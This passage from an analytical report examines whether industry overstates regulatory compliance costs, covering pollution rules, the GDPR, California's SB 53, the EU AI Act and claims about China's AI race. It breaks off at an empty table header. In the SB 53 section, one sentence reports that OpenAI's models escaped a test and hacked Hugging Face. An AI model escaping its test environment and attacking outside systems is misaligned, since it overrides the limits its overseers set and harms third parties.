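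Agencies also change rules after estimating their cost. They often propose a strict version and soften it in response to comments, sometimes days before publication, when their economists may have no time to revise the figures. Changes after publication can also make an estimate out of date. The EPA expected its 1986 ban on the pesticide dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then allowed farmers in several southern states to use another pesticide, paraquat, and they saved about $400,000 a year instead. Paraquat also harms the environment, so part of the saving came from giving up some of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

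Some forecasts assume that a rule will affect more firms or workers than it does. OSHA expected its limits on cotton dust to cost textile manufacturers $280 million a year, but they spent about $83 million. OSHA had overestimated the number of plants and workers affected, and textile companies were replacing old machinery anyway because of foreign competition. Spending can also fall below a forecast because companies don't fully comply with the rule. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million on safer coke ovens, but they spent $5 million to $7 million, largely for this reason.

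Finally, agencies sometimes publish the highest plausible cost in case a company challenges the rule in court. Companies also have an incentive to point out estimates that are too low but not those that are too high, so more of the overestimates go uncorrected.

### The price of sulphur dioxide permits

Sulphur dioxide from power plants causes acid rain. Under a 1990 US law, power plants need a permit for each ton they emit, and they can trade these permits. A plant that can avoid emitting a ton for less than the price of a permit profits by doing so and selling the permit. The permit price is therefore roughly what it costs the industry to avoid one more ton.

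Early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 per ton. By January 1999 a permit cost about $150, and environmentalists took the gap as proof that industry had hugely overestimated the cost. Harrington and colleagues cite research that compares a forecast permit price of $250 with an actual price of about $125. A comparison based on the total cost of the programme's first phase gives a third result.

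| Measure | Forecast | Later estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest early industry figure, per ton | $1,500 | About $150 | 10 times too high |
| Price of a permit | $250 | About $125 | Twice too high |
| Total cost of the first phase, per year | $450–860 million | $726–832 million | Within the forecast range |

The total cost could match the forecast even though the price of a permit was half of what economists had expected, because the price reflects only the cost of cutting one more ton of emissions. The total also includes what many plants had already spent on scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, and on cutting emissions by more than the law required. They saved the spare permits for a stricter second phase.

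Better technology explains part of the fall in price. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers would remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Plants designed for high-sulphur coal could also mix in far more low-sulphur coal than engineers had expected. But part of the fall had nothing to do with the 1990 law. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states much cheaper to transport, and this and other outside changes cut emissions by about two million tons. Neither supporters nor opponents of the law can attribute the effects of such outside changes to it.

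### Simpson's objection

Simpson argues that even an unbiased forecaster would produce the pattern in these surveys, where most forecasts are too high and the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is above one. He shows that neither feature is enough to establish bias.

Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $50 million and a 10% chance of costing $550 million because something goes badly wrong. The unbiased forecast is the average, $100 million, which is too high nine times out of ten. Such a distribution is skewed, and Simpson gives reasons to expect skew in the costs of rules. Economists often calculate total cost as the cost per plant times the number of plants. If each of these numbers is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the product is below its own average about 60% of the time.

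The ratio is misleading even without skew. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the forecast is again $100 million. The ratio of forecast to actual cost is then either 2 or two thirds, which average 1.33. A reader might conclude that the forecaster exaggerates by a third, although the forecast equals the average cost. The average ratio exceeds 1 because dividing by a small actual cost raises the ratio more than dividing by a large one lowers it, an example of Jensen's inequality. Dividing the actual cost by the forecast instead gives 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

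Simpson therefore proposed a different test, which fits a straight line through the data:

**Actual cost = intercept + slope × forecast cost**

If agencies' forecasts are unbiased, the intercept should be zero and the slope one. He tested this on 18 rules from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, and found an intercept of −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and a slope of 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Both are close enough to the unbiased values that the differences could be due to chance.

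The test is too weak to show that the forecasts were unbiased. With a standard error of that size, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13, so if the intercept is zero, actual costs could average anywhere from 23% below the forecasts to 13% above them. Only one of the 18 rules came from the EPA, and eight came from the Netherlands, where forecasts were unusually accurate. The journal version of *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015) warns that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited data is not a strong argument for accepting it. The test does give a reason not to reduce an agency's forecast automatically. Single forecasts can also be very inaccurate, since one rule cost nearly five times its forecast and another less than a tenth.

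Simpson deliberately left industry's forecasts out of this test. His arithmetic applies to them as well, but it doesn't easily explain 12 overestimates out of 12. If each unbiased forecast had a 60% chance of being too high, all 12 would be too high about twice in a thousand times. The result would be less surprising if costs were more skewed, or if Goodstein and Hodges happened to choose striking cases. The comparisons between industry and regulators are harder to dismiss. Both sides were forecasting the same actual cost, so skew alone doesn't explain why industry was further off.

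### Threats to move abroad

AI companies' warnings about China resemble an older claim that strict environmental rules drive factories abroad, which research has found to be partly correct. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that such rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where companies build plants, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with other influences, such as transport costs and distance from customers. The rules also encouraged companies to develop cleaner technology, but the benefits did not appear large enough to cover the companies' costs.

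The European Union accepted a stronger version of the claim when it designed its carbon market, in which companies need a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. To keep factories from leaving, it gave free permits to industries it considered at risk. Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner tested this policy in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014). They interviewed managers at more than 700 manufacturing companies in six European countries about how carbon prices would affect their decisions to close plants or move production. Interviewers scored the answers without telling managers how the scoring worked, which made it harder for managers to exaggerate strategically.

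Martin and colleagues found that the EU was paying far more than necessary, because many of the companies that received free permits were unlikely to leave. Suppose that one plant would stay without any help and another would leave unless it received €8 million. If the government splits €10 million equally, the second plant leaves. If it gives the second plant €8 million, both stay and €2 million is left over. The researchers calculated that distributing the same total according to each company's risk of leaving would have more than halved expected job losses. Some companies did have reason to leave, but the EU could not identify them by industry alone. These findings rely on what managers expected to do, not on records of companies that actually moved.

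### Real losses under Europe's data protection law

Studies of compliance costs leave out much of what companies now complain about. Harrington and colleagues list discouraged investment, slower innovation and the diversion of managers' attention among the costs that agencies do not normally count. A rule can therefore require less spending on equipment and staff than forecast and still do serious harm. The best evidence of such harm in the digital economy comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and it covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

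*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared European technology ventures with American ones before and after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Some of the gap may be money that investors moved from Europe to America, which the comparison counts twice, but losing that money would still be competitive harm. The study covers only the first months, when investors knew least about how strictly governments would enforce the law.

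In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

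*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) disputes that the GDPR clearly caused apps to leave Google's store. Less than 18% of the store's revenue came from Europe, so a developer with mostly American or Asian customers would have had little reason to close an app everywhere because of a European law. App downloads also rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, but this is weaker evidence, since downloads might have grown faster without the GDPR, and people could have been downloading the apps that remained. To settle the question, researchers would need Google's records of why apps left.

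The law also seems to have helped the largest companies at the expense of small ones, at least at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that provide them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, says Facebook and Google benefited most and concludes that smaller companies are increasingly at a disadvantage. But Johnson and colleagues found that the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018 and lasted only among advertising suppliers.

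Company accounts show a similar difference between large and small firms. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) compared companies in 61 countries by their exposure to European customers. Profits at exposed companies fell by 8% and sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were hardly affected.

The GDPR can also make losses look larger than they are. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) used web analytics from 1,084 online firms and found that recorded page views and sales revenue from EU users fell by about 12%. Part of this fall was real, and the rest occurred because users who refused consent stopped appearing in the data.

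All these studies measure costs but not the value of the privacy that people gained. They also do not compare the results with companies' predictions, so they cannot show whether industry's warnings about the GDPR were accurate. They do show that a digital rule can cause competitive harm in the strict sense, since small firms lost ground to Google and Facebook even though the law applied to all of them.

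### What to presume about AI rules

When an industry forecasts what companies will spend on audits, staff and paperwork under a law such as the EU's AI Act, legislators can reasonably presume that the forecast is too high. It may well be more than twice the eventual cost. Past forecasts don't justify reducing each new one by a fixed percentage, because the errors varied too much and the rules that researchers studied were not a random sample. The case for reducing a government agency's forecast at all is weak.

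The presumption does not extend to claims about lost investment or fewer start-ups, because the studies of direct costs did not measure those losses and the GDPR studies found some of them. A small developer's warning that a law will favour its largest competitors therefore deserves closer attention than a large developer's complaint about legal bills. Even so, the GDPR restricts how companies throughout the economy use personal data, while a law requiring a few frontier developers to publish safety reports would not apply to most small firms.

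The studies measure how far forecasts were from actual costs, not how often companies complain about harmful rules and how often about harmless ones, which the official in the earlier example needed to know. They also cover only rules that governments adopted. As Simpson points out, nobody can check a forecast for a rule that never took effect. If legislators dropped some rules because industry correctly warned that they would be ruinous, the studies leave out those warnings.

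AI may also differ from the industries in these studies. A power plant had to remove the same pollutant every year, so engineers could make the process cheaper. For a developer that must test each new model for dangerous abilities, better software may reduce the cost of each test, but more capable models may need more tests. Past pollution rules do not show which effect will be larger.

Fraas and colleagues recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they plan how to measure its cost, including which data to collect and which firms to use for comparison. For an AI law, this would mean recording, before the law takes effect, how long developers take to release models, how many hours they spend on safety tests and how many new companies enter the market.

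## What AI safety rules cost the companies they bind

AI safety laws are too recent for the kind of retrospective studies economists have done of pollution rules. But companies made predictions about several of these laws, and some of those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that the models lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, 2025).

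OpenAI argued that duties such as outside evaluation and incident reporting would hinder innovation and disadvantage American firms, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also warned that the bill could drive advanced research abroad. Meta thought the required risk assessments were too broad. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator feared the bill would harm start-ups, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic would have had the same duties as OpenAI, but its letter cautiously favoured the amended bill. Because the two companies trained similar models in the same city, their compliance costs would have differed much less than their positions on the bill did.

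Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody can find out which letter was right. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most advanced models, and he did not give cost as his main reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

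### SB 53 in its first year

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators had weakened the bill after industry lobbying, dropping provisions on safety and liability. The law does not require developers to undergo outside audits or get permission to release a model.

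SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the main requirements:

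- Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.
- All frontier developers must publish reports on their models, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and give employees a way to raise concerns without retaliation.

A large developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

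Suppose a company needs 20 people to do this work, at $400,000 each. That would cost $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold. Anthropic took in $8 million in just over an hour in the third quarter of 2026. The law probably adds less than this to costs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before it existed and would employ some of these people anyway.

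It is unclear whether any developer has delayed a release because of SB 53. Companies do not have to publish what they spend on complying with the law, and outsiders could easily miss a delay of a few days. The best-known delays of 2026, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos and its suspension of two models in June, had other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic are both still based in San Francisco.

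OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). OpenAI also had its reputation to repair, because its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But by then it had worked under the law for more than seven months, and it would be unlikely to ask for more duties if it had found the existing ones ruinous.

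Even if SB 53 costs companies little, stricter rules could cost them more. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but an audit can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Newsom then ordered officials to speed up this work and consider placing auditors inside frontier companies. In November the state recommended further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements SB 53 to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

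### Other states' laws and small firms

Trade associations say that differing state laws burden small firms most. Frontier safety laws are a poor example. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so it doesn't cover an ordinary start-up. A start-up that raised the money and trained such a model would be a frontier developer, but the law's extra duties for large developers wouldn't apply until its revenue passed $500 million.

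New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, uses the same $500 million threshold. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as rules for the most powerful models. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a developer can probably reuse much of its California work in the other two states. The Illinois audit is the main additional cost.

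The rules may still affect small firms indirectly. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to check their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting obligations. For most of them, this takes some hours of a lawyer's time.

The complaint is more convincing when it concerns other state laws. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* lists California's laws on deepfakes, watermarking, children's online safety and automated decisions. These laws can affect companies that have never trained a large model, and their definitions may differ from state to state. A lobbyist who cites the total number of state AI bills as a reason to block frontier safety laws is using the burden of one group of laws to argue against another.

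### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

In May 2023, Altman threatened to leave Europe over a draft of the AI Act, which OpenAI was also lobbying to change. The company argued that models like GPT-4 should have strict obligations only if someone adapted them for a specific use, and it tried to delay transparency requirements and limit liability, according to the Future of Life Institute. The final Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but its text differs from the draft Altman objected to. His threat may therefore have been sincere even though OpenAI stayed.

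In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The refusal is only weak evidence that the code is expensive, because refusing had few consequences for Meta, which must still obey the Act but now has to show its compliance in some other way. Its competitors' signatures suggest that a frontier developer can afford the commitments.

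Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It apparently found the safety commitments easier to accept than the others.

### The €31 billion estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

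The Center took much of its data from a study that the Commission had ordered from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consulting firms. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how long each required task would take and what the time, outside services and extra staff would cost. For an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, they arrived at these figures:

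| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Quality of training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be "high-risk" and have to meet these requirements. They also expected costs in 2025 to be about 36% lower, because companies would do some of the work without a law and would become more efficient with practice. They estimated that the global AI industry would pay €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025.

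In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the think tank CEPS accused the Center of misusing its study. The Center had probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment, which assumes that every system is high-risk and that no company already does any of the required work. The table starts from the Center's total and shows how much these two assumptions matter.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Five-year cost if companies do none of the work already | Five-year cost after the 36% reduction |
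|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.0 billion | €19.8 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion | €6.9 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.0 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.0 billion |

The 35% is the Center's own estimate of the share of the economy, by value, in high-risk sectors. CEPS objected that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide on admission. Under CEPS's assumptions, the estimated cost falls from €31 billion to about €2 billion.

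Mueller defended his estimate in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). He said it included the cost of a quality management system, the set of procedures that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have. Commission staff had left this cost out because they thought most of these providers already had such a system. Mueller also said the debate depended on how many AI systems would count as high-risk, and the table supports this. His estimate excluded losses he thought could not be quantified, such as investors avoiding European start-ups and entrepreneurs moving abroad, according to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021).

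The official estimates may be too low. CEPS's study left out external legal advice. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) assumed that compliance would take up to 4% or 5% of investment in high-risk AI, and so estimated a cost of only €100 million to €500 million by 2025. CEPS's figures imply about 11%, even after the 36% reduction. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, call the Center a high-profile American lobbyist but also criticise the Commission's analysis.

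Estimates like these can also circulate for years. The Parliament Magazine's later article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* has the old total in its title. It also reports an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, the same as the top of CEPS's range. An official should find out whether DIGITALEUROPE made its own calculation before counting the two annual figures as separate evidence.

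#### The cost to a small European firm

The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that a total compliance cost does not show whether small firms bear a disproportionate share. CEPS's figures for a single company are more useful for judging that. Setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. The Center combined these figures to arrive at a cost of up to €400,000.

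Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, applied a cost of this size to a company with €10 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin, and found that its profit would fall by 40%. By CEPS's figures, setting up the system would take 19% to 33% of that company's profit for one year, and maintaining it would take about 7% each year. A company that already has such a system would pay much less, but the share would be larger for the many small firms with far less than €10 million in revenue. The Commission wrote that small firms with high-risk products would have "similar costs as large companies".

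#### Postponement

Nobody can test these forecasts yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that this could significantly increase companies' costs.

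The companies were right to complain about this, because a company cannot prepare efficiently for a test that nobody has written. The extra cost arose because governments and standards bodies were late with their work, and it would have arisen even if the duties themselves were cheap to meet. The extra time may also bring the eventual costs below the forecasts, as with older rules.

### Products withheld from Europe

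Companies often say that European rules force them to release products late. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made this claim about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits how very large online platforms can use their market power. At a July 2025 workshop, it said the law was delaying new technologies and making Europeans "second-class" digital citizens, according to *Digital Markets Act Workshops* (Kirkwood, 2025).

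Some AI products reached the EU later than the United States. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions. The assistant Meta AI reached American users in September 2023 and EU users in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features, Apple Intelligence, to American iPhones in October 2024 and to EU iPhones about five months later.

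The DMA's rules for Apple covered the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, and Apple made the features available on Macs in Europe in October 2024. A lack of translations or of European demand therefore can't explain iPhone users' wait, which was due either to the law or to how Apple chose to respond to it. Apple opposed the DMA and had an interest in making it unpopular, so outsiders can't tell how much of the five-month delay its engineers needed.

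A delayed release can put a company at a competitive disadvantage, as when ChatGPT was already available in Europe while Google was waiting to release Bard there. But data protection law delayed Bard and Meta AI, and competition law delayed Apple Intelligence. All three products arrived before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose or high-risk AI applied, so their delays are weak evidence of how much safety rules harm companies.

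### Meta's 590,000 hours

ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the DMA, the equivalent of 355 full-time engineers spending a year on "compliance documentation rather than product".

The number comes from a report that Meta (2024) published on 6 March 2024, as the DMA requires. Meta wrote that it had needed more than 590,000 hours of engineering and technical work over two years to change its products. That is equivalent to about 177 engineers working full time for two years. They built screens where users choose how Meta combines their data, tools for moving data to other services, and a way for other messaging services to connect to WhatsApp. ITIF wrongly described these two years of product changes as one year of paperwork.

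Meta made the opposite mistake when it described the hours as more than six decades of engineering work, which is correct only if an engineer works 24 hours a day. At the roughly 1,660 hours a year that ITIF's calculation implies, the total is about 355 years.

If an hour of an engineer's time costs Meta $300, including stock and overheads, or about $500,000 a year per engineer, the 590,000 hours cost $177 million. Meta's revenue was $116.6 billion in 2022 and $134.9 billion in 2023, so the work cost about 0.07% of its combined revenue for the two years, or about 12 hours of revenue. Even at $1,000 an hour, it would be only 0.23%. The 590,000 hours is Meta's own figure, and nobody outside the company has audited it.

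The DMA has had more expensive consequences for Meta. In April 2025, the Commission fined the company €200 million because it had offered users only a choice between personalised advertising and a paid subscription. Meta (2025) said that having to change its business model amounted to a "multi-billion-dollar tariff". If less personalised advertising reduced $30 billion in annual European revenue by a hypothetical 10%, Meta would lose $3 billion a year, more than 30 times the annual cost of the engineering work. Even a 1% reduction would exceed that cost.

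Some of the engineering work also turned out to be unnecessary. Meta (2026) reports that it built compliance tools for Facebook Marketplace "at substantial cost" before the Commission decided that the DMA should not apply to that service. Apple says it spent hundreds of thousands of engineering hours on the DMA while the Commission kept changing its demands (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The DMA, however, is a competition law. It requires Meta to give rivals and users more control over existing services, and does not involve testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The 590,000 hours therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of an AI safety rule.

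### Do foreign rules weaken American AI companies?

ITIF's broader argument, which does not depend on the number of hours, is that many foreign technology laws apply mainly to the few large American companies that pay for much of the West's frontier AI development. According to ITIF, the DMA's strictest rules cover five American companies and only one Chinese service. American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines but provide only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. In 2024 the EU collected $6.7 billion from American technology companies.

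The burden also grows as other countries copy Europe. ITIF names seven that have proposed or passed similar rules, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Each new law may require another version of the same product, which takes engineers away from other work and reduces the advantage of selling one product worldwide. The engineers' time may matter more than the money, because an AI model can lose its lead within months and good engineers are harder to hire quickly than lawyers.

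The argument is plausible for some of these laws, but ITIF's figures do not measure the damage well. A company pays a fine for breaking a law, so fines are not a cost of complying with it. The GDPR allows larger fines for companies with larger worldwide revenue, so even-handed regulators would collect most of the money from a few very large companies, most of them American. To show discrimination, ITIF would have to compare American and European companies of similar size that had committed similar breaches.

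The amounts are also small for companies of this size. If Meta alone had paid the whole $6.7 billion, that would have equaled about 4% of its 2024 revenue. The 177 engineers were about 0.3% of Meta's staff at the end of 2023, and people who build consent screens can't necessarily train frontier models. ITIF also warns of AI Act fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue, but that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI, and the maximum for most other breaches is 3%.

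European developers have complained about the AI Act too. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany persuaded their governments to oppose parts of it during the negotiations. They would have had little reason to do so if the Act mainly burdened their American competitors. Chinese companies that sell AI in the EU also have to obey it, but that doesn't settle whether such costs help China more generally.

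ITIF's evidence still supports the claims that competition and privacy laws have delayed some American products and may have reduced Meta's advertising revenue. None of the losses ITIF measures comes from an AI safety rule.

### Which costs matter to which companies

Paperwork, delay, liability and withheld products affect large and small developers differently.

| Type of cost | Frontier developer | Small developer |
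|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and audits | A tiny share of revenue | Can take a large share of profit, unless the law exempts small firms |
| Delay before release | Can postpone billions of dollars in revenue | Dangerous if the company runs out of money while waiting |
| Liability for damage | Potentially the largest cost, because the company can pay | Can bankrupt the company, but cannot cost it more than it owns |
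| Withheld products | Lost sales in one market, usually for a limited time | Loss of a model on which its own product depends |

A testing rule would affect a frontier developer mainly through delay. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, the shortest wait that Amodei proposes, 60 days, would postpone $1 billion in revenue. The staff in the SB 53 example cost $8 million a year, and SB 53 has no waiting period. The two rules are so different that the cost of complying with one is weak evidence against the other.

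Liability can also cost far more than paperwork. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, a developer that must pay for all of it faces an expected cost of $100 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in assets would lose at most those assets, so its expected cost is $200,000 a year, although investors or customers may insist that it insure itself for more. Large developers therefore have the most to gain when legislators remove liability from a bill, as they did in SB 53, or offer to reduce it in return for an audit. Removing liability shifts the cost of the damage from the developer to the victims without changing the total cost to society.

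## The argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States

Even if a safety rule costs a company little, its opponents can argue that the United States cannot afford any delay because Chinese developers are so close behind. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This argument justifies rejecting a rule only if four premises are true:

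1. The rule slows American developers.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down as much.
3. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter and durable enough to be worth keeping.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

A legislator who thinks each of the argument's four premises is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others, should give the whole argument only a 41% chance of being sound.

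Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions, but his evidence is stronger against some than others.

### Whether safety rules cause delay

Google told the White House in 2025 that policymakers had long paid too much attention to the risks of AI and had often ignored how misguided rules harm innovation and competitiveness. The best evidence that rules can do such harm comes from China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while they completed a mandatory security assessment. SB 53, by contrast, does not impose a waiting period before release.

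Abiri argues that well-designed rules can save time. He points out that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40%. Companies that completed the tests raised 6.6 times as much investment as others. IBM reported that common standards for documenting data cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58%.

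These examples are weak support for his claim. The drug figures show that a fast review is better than a slow one, but a company that faced no review would have waited even less. Companies that pass a regulator's tests were probably better investments to begin with. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily and measured the benefit itself. None of the examples concerns a frontier developer. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing an estimate that American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year, with small banks suffering most. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the length of any delay depends mainly on how legislators design the rule.

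### China's own rules

China had been regulating AI for about three years when David Sacks defended President Trump's repeal of an AI order issued by President Biden in January 2025. Sacks wrote that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes China's rules as the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years. The government began with recommendation algorithms in 2021 and then restricted deepfakes. Its most important regulation, in 2023, covers generative AI and requires developers to register models with the government and test them before offering them to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as age discrimination or subverting state power, and a model must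 answer at least 90% of them acceptably. Developers must also screen their training data. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users.

At first, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Approvals then became more common. According to Abiri, 11 companies had received approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had completed registration by March 2025. Sheehan attributes the improvement partly to regulators' growing experience. Regulators met developers often, issued narrow rules quickly, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write.

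When China's 2023 regulation took effect, its best models were far behind American ones. The gap then shrank, though it had seemed likely to grow. This refutes the claim that a country that regulates AI must lose the race. Opponents of the American testing order of June 2026 would also have to explain why a voluntary 30-day test would do more damage than China's compulsory review, which lasted months.

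China's progress under regulation does not show that the rules didn't slow its developers, because nobody knows how fast they would have caught up without them. Suppose their lag fell from 18 months to eight with the rules but would have fallen to six without them. The rules would have set them back two months even though the gap narrowed by ten. Sheehan himself says that regulation did not cause China's progress. He thinks talent, capital and compute matter far more than policy. China trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba can build at scale. Chinese developers may also have gained a great deal by distilling American models.

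There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the example to the United States. The Chinese regulation applies to services for the public, so a developer can keep researching while it waits for approval. The government also dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, partly because it wanted the industry to grow. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, calls China's approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. This seems to conflict with Sheehan's description, but a government can be strict about political content and lenient about most other risks. China was also catching up, which is usually easier than inventing something first, so its experience is weak evidence of how a leader would fare under similar rules.

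### Measures of the lead

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). A week later, two government institutes found that Kimi was far behind American models at hacking. Both results can be right, because how Kimi compares with American models depends on the task.

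Some organisations express the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage of a score and others as months. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, uses a percentage. Its figure averaged 10% to 15% in the year before the decline described in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a lower figure in October. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) all estimate the gap in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* includes the UK AISI estimate. The most recent comparisons are in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which Tom's Hardware published in November.

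| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
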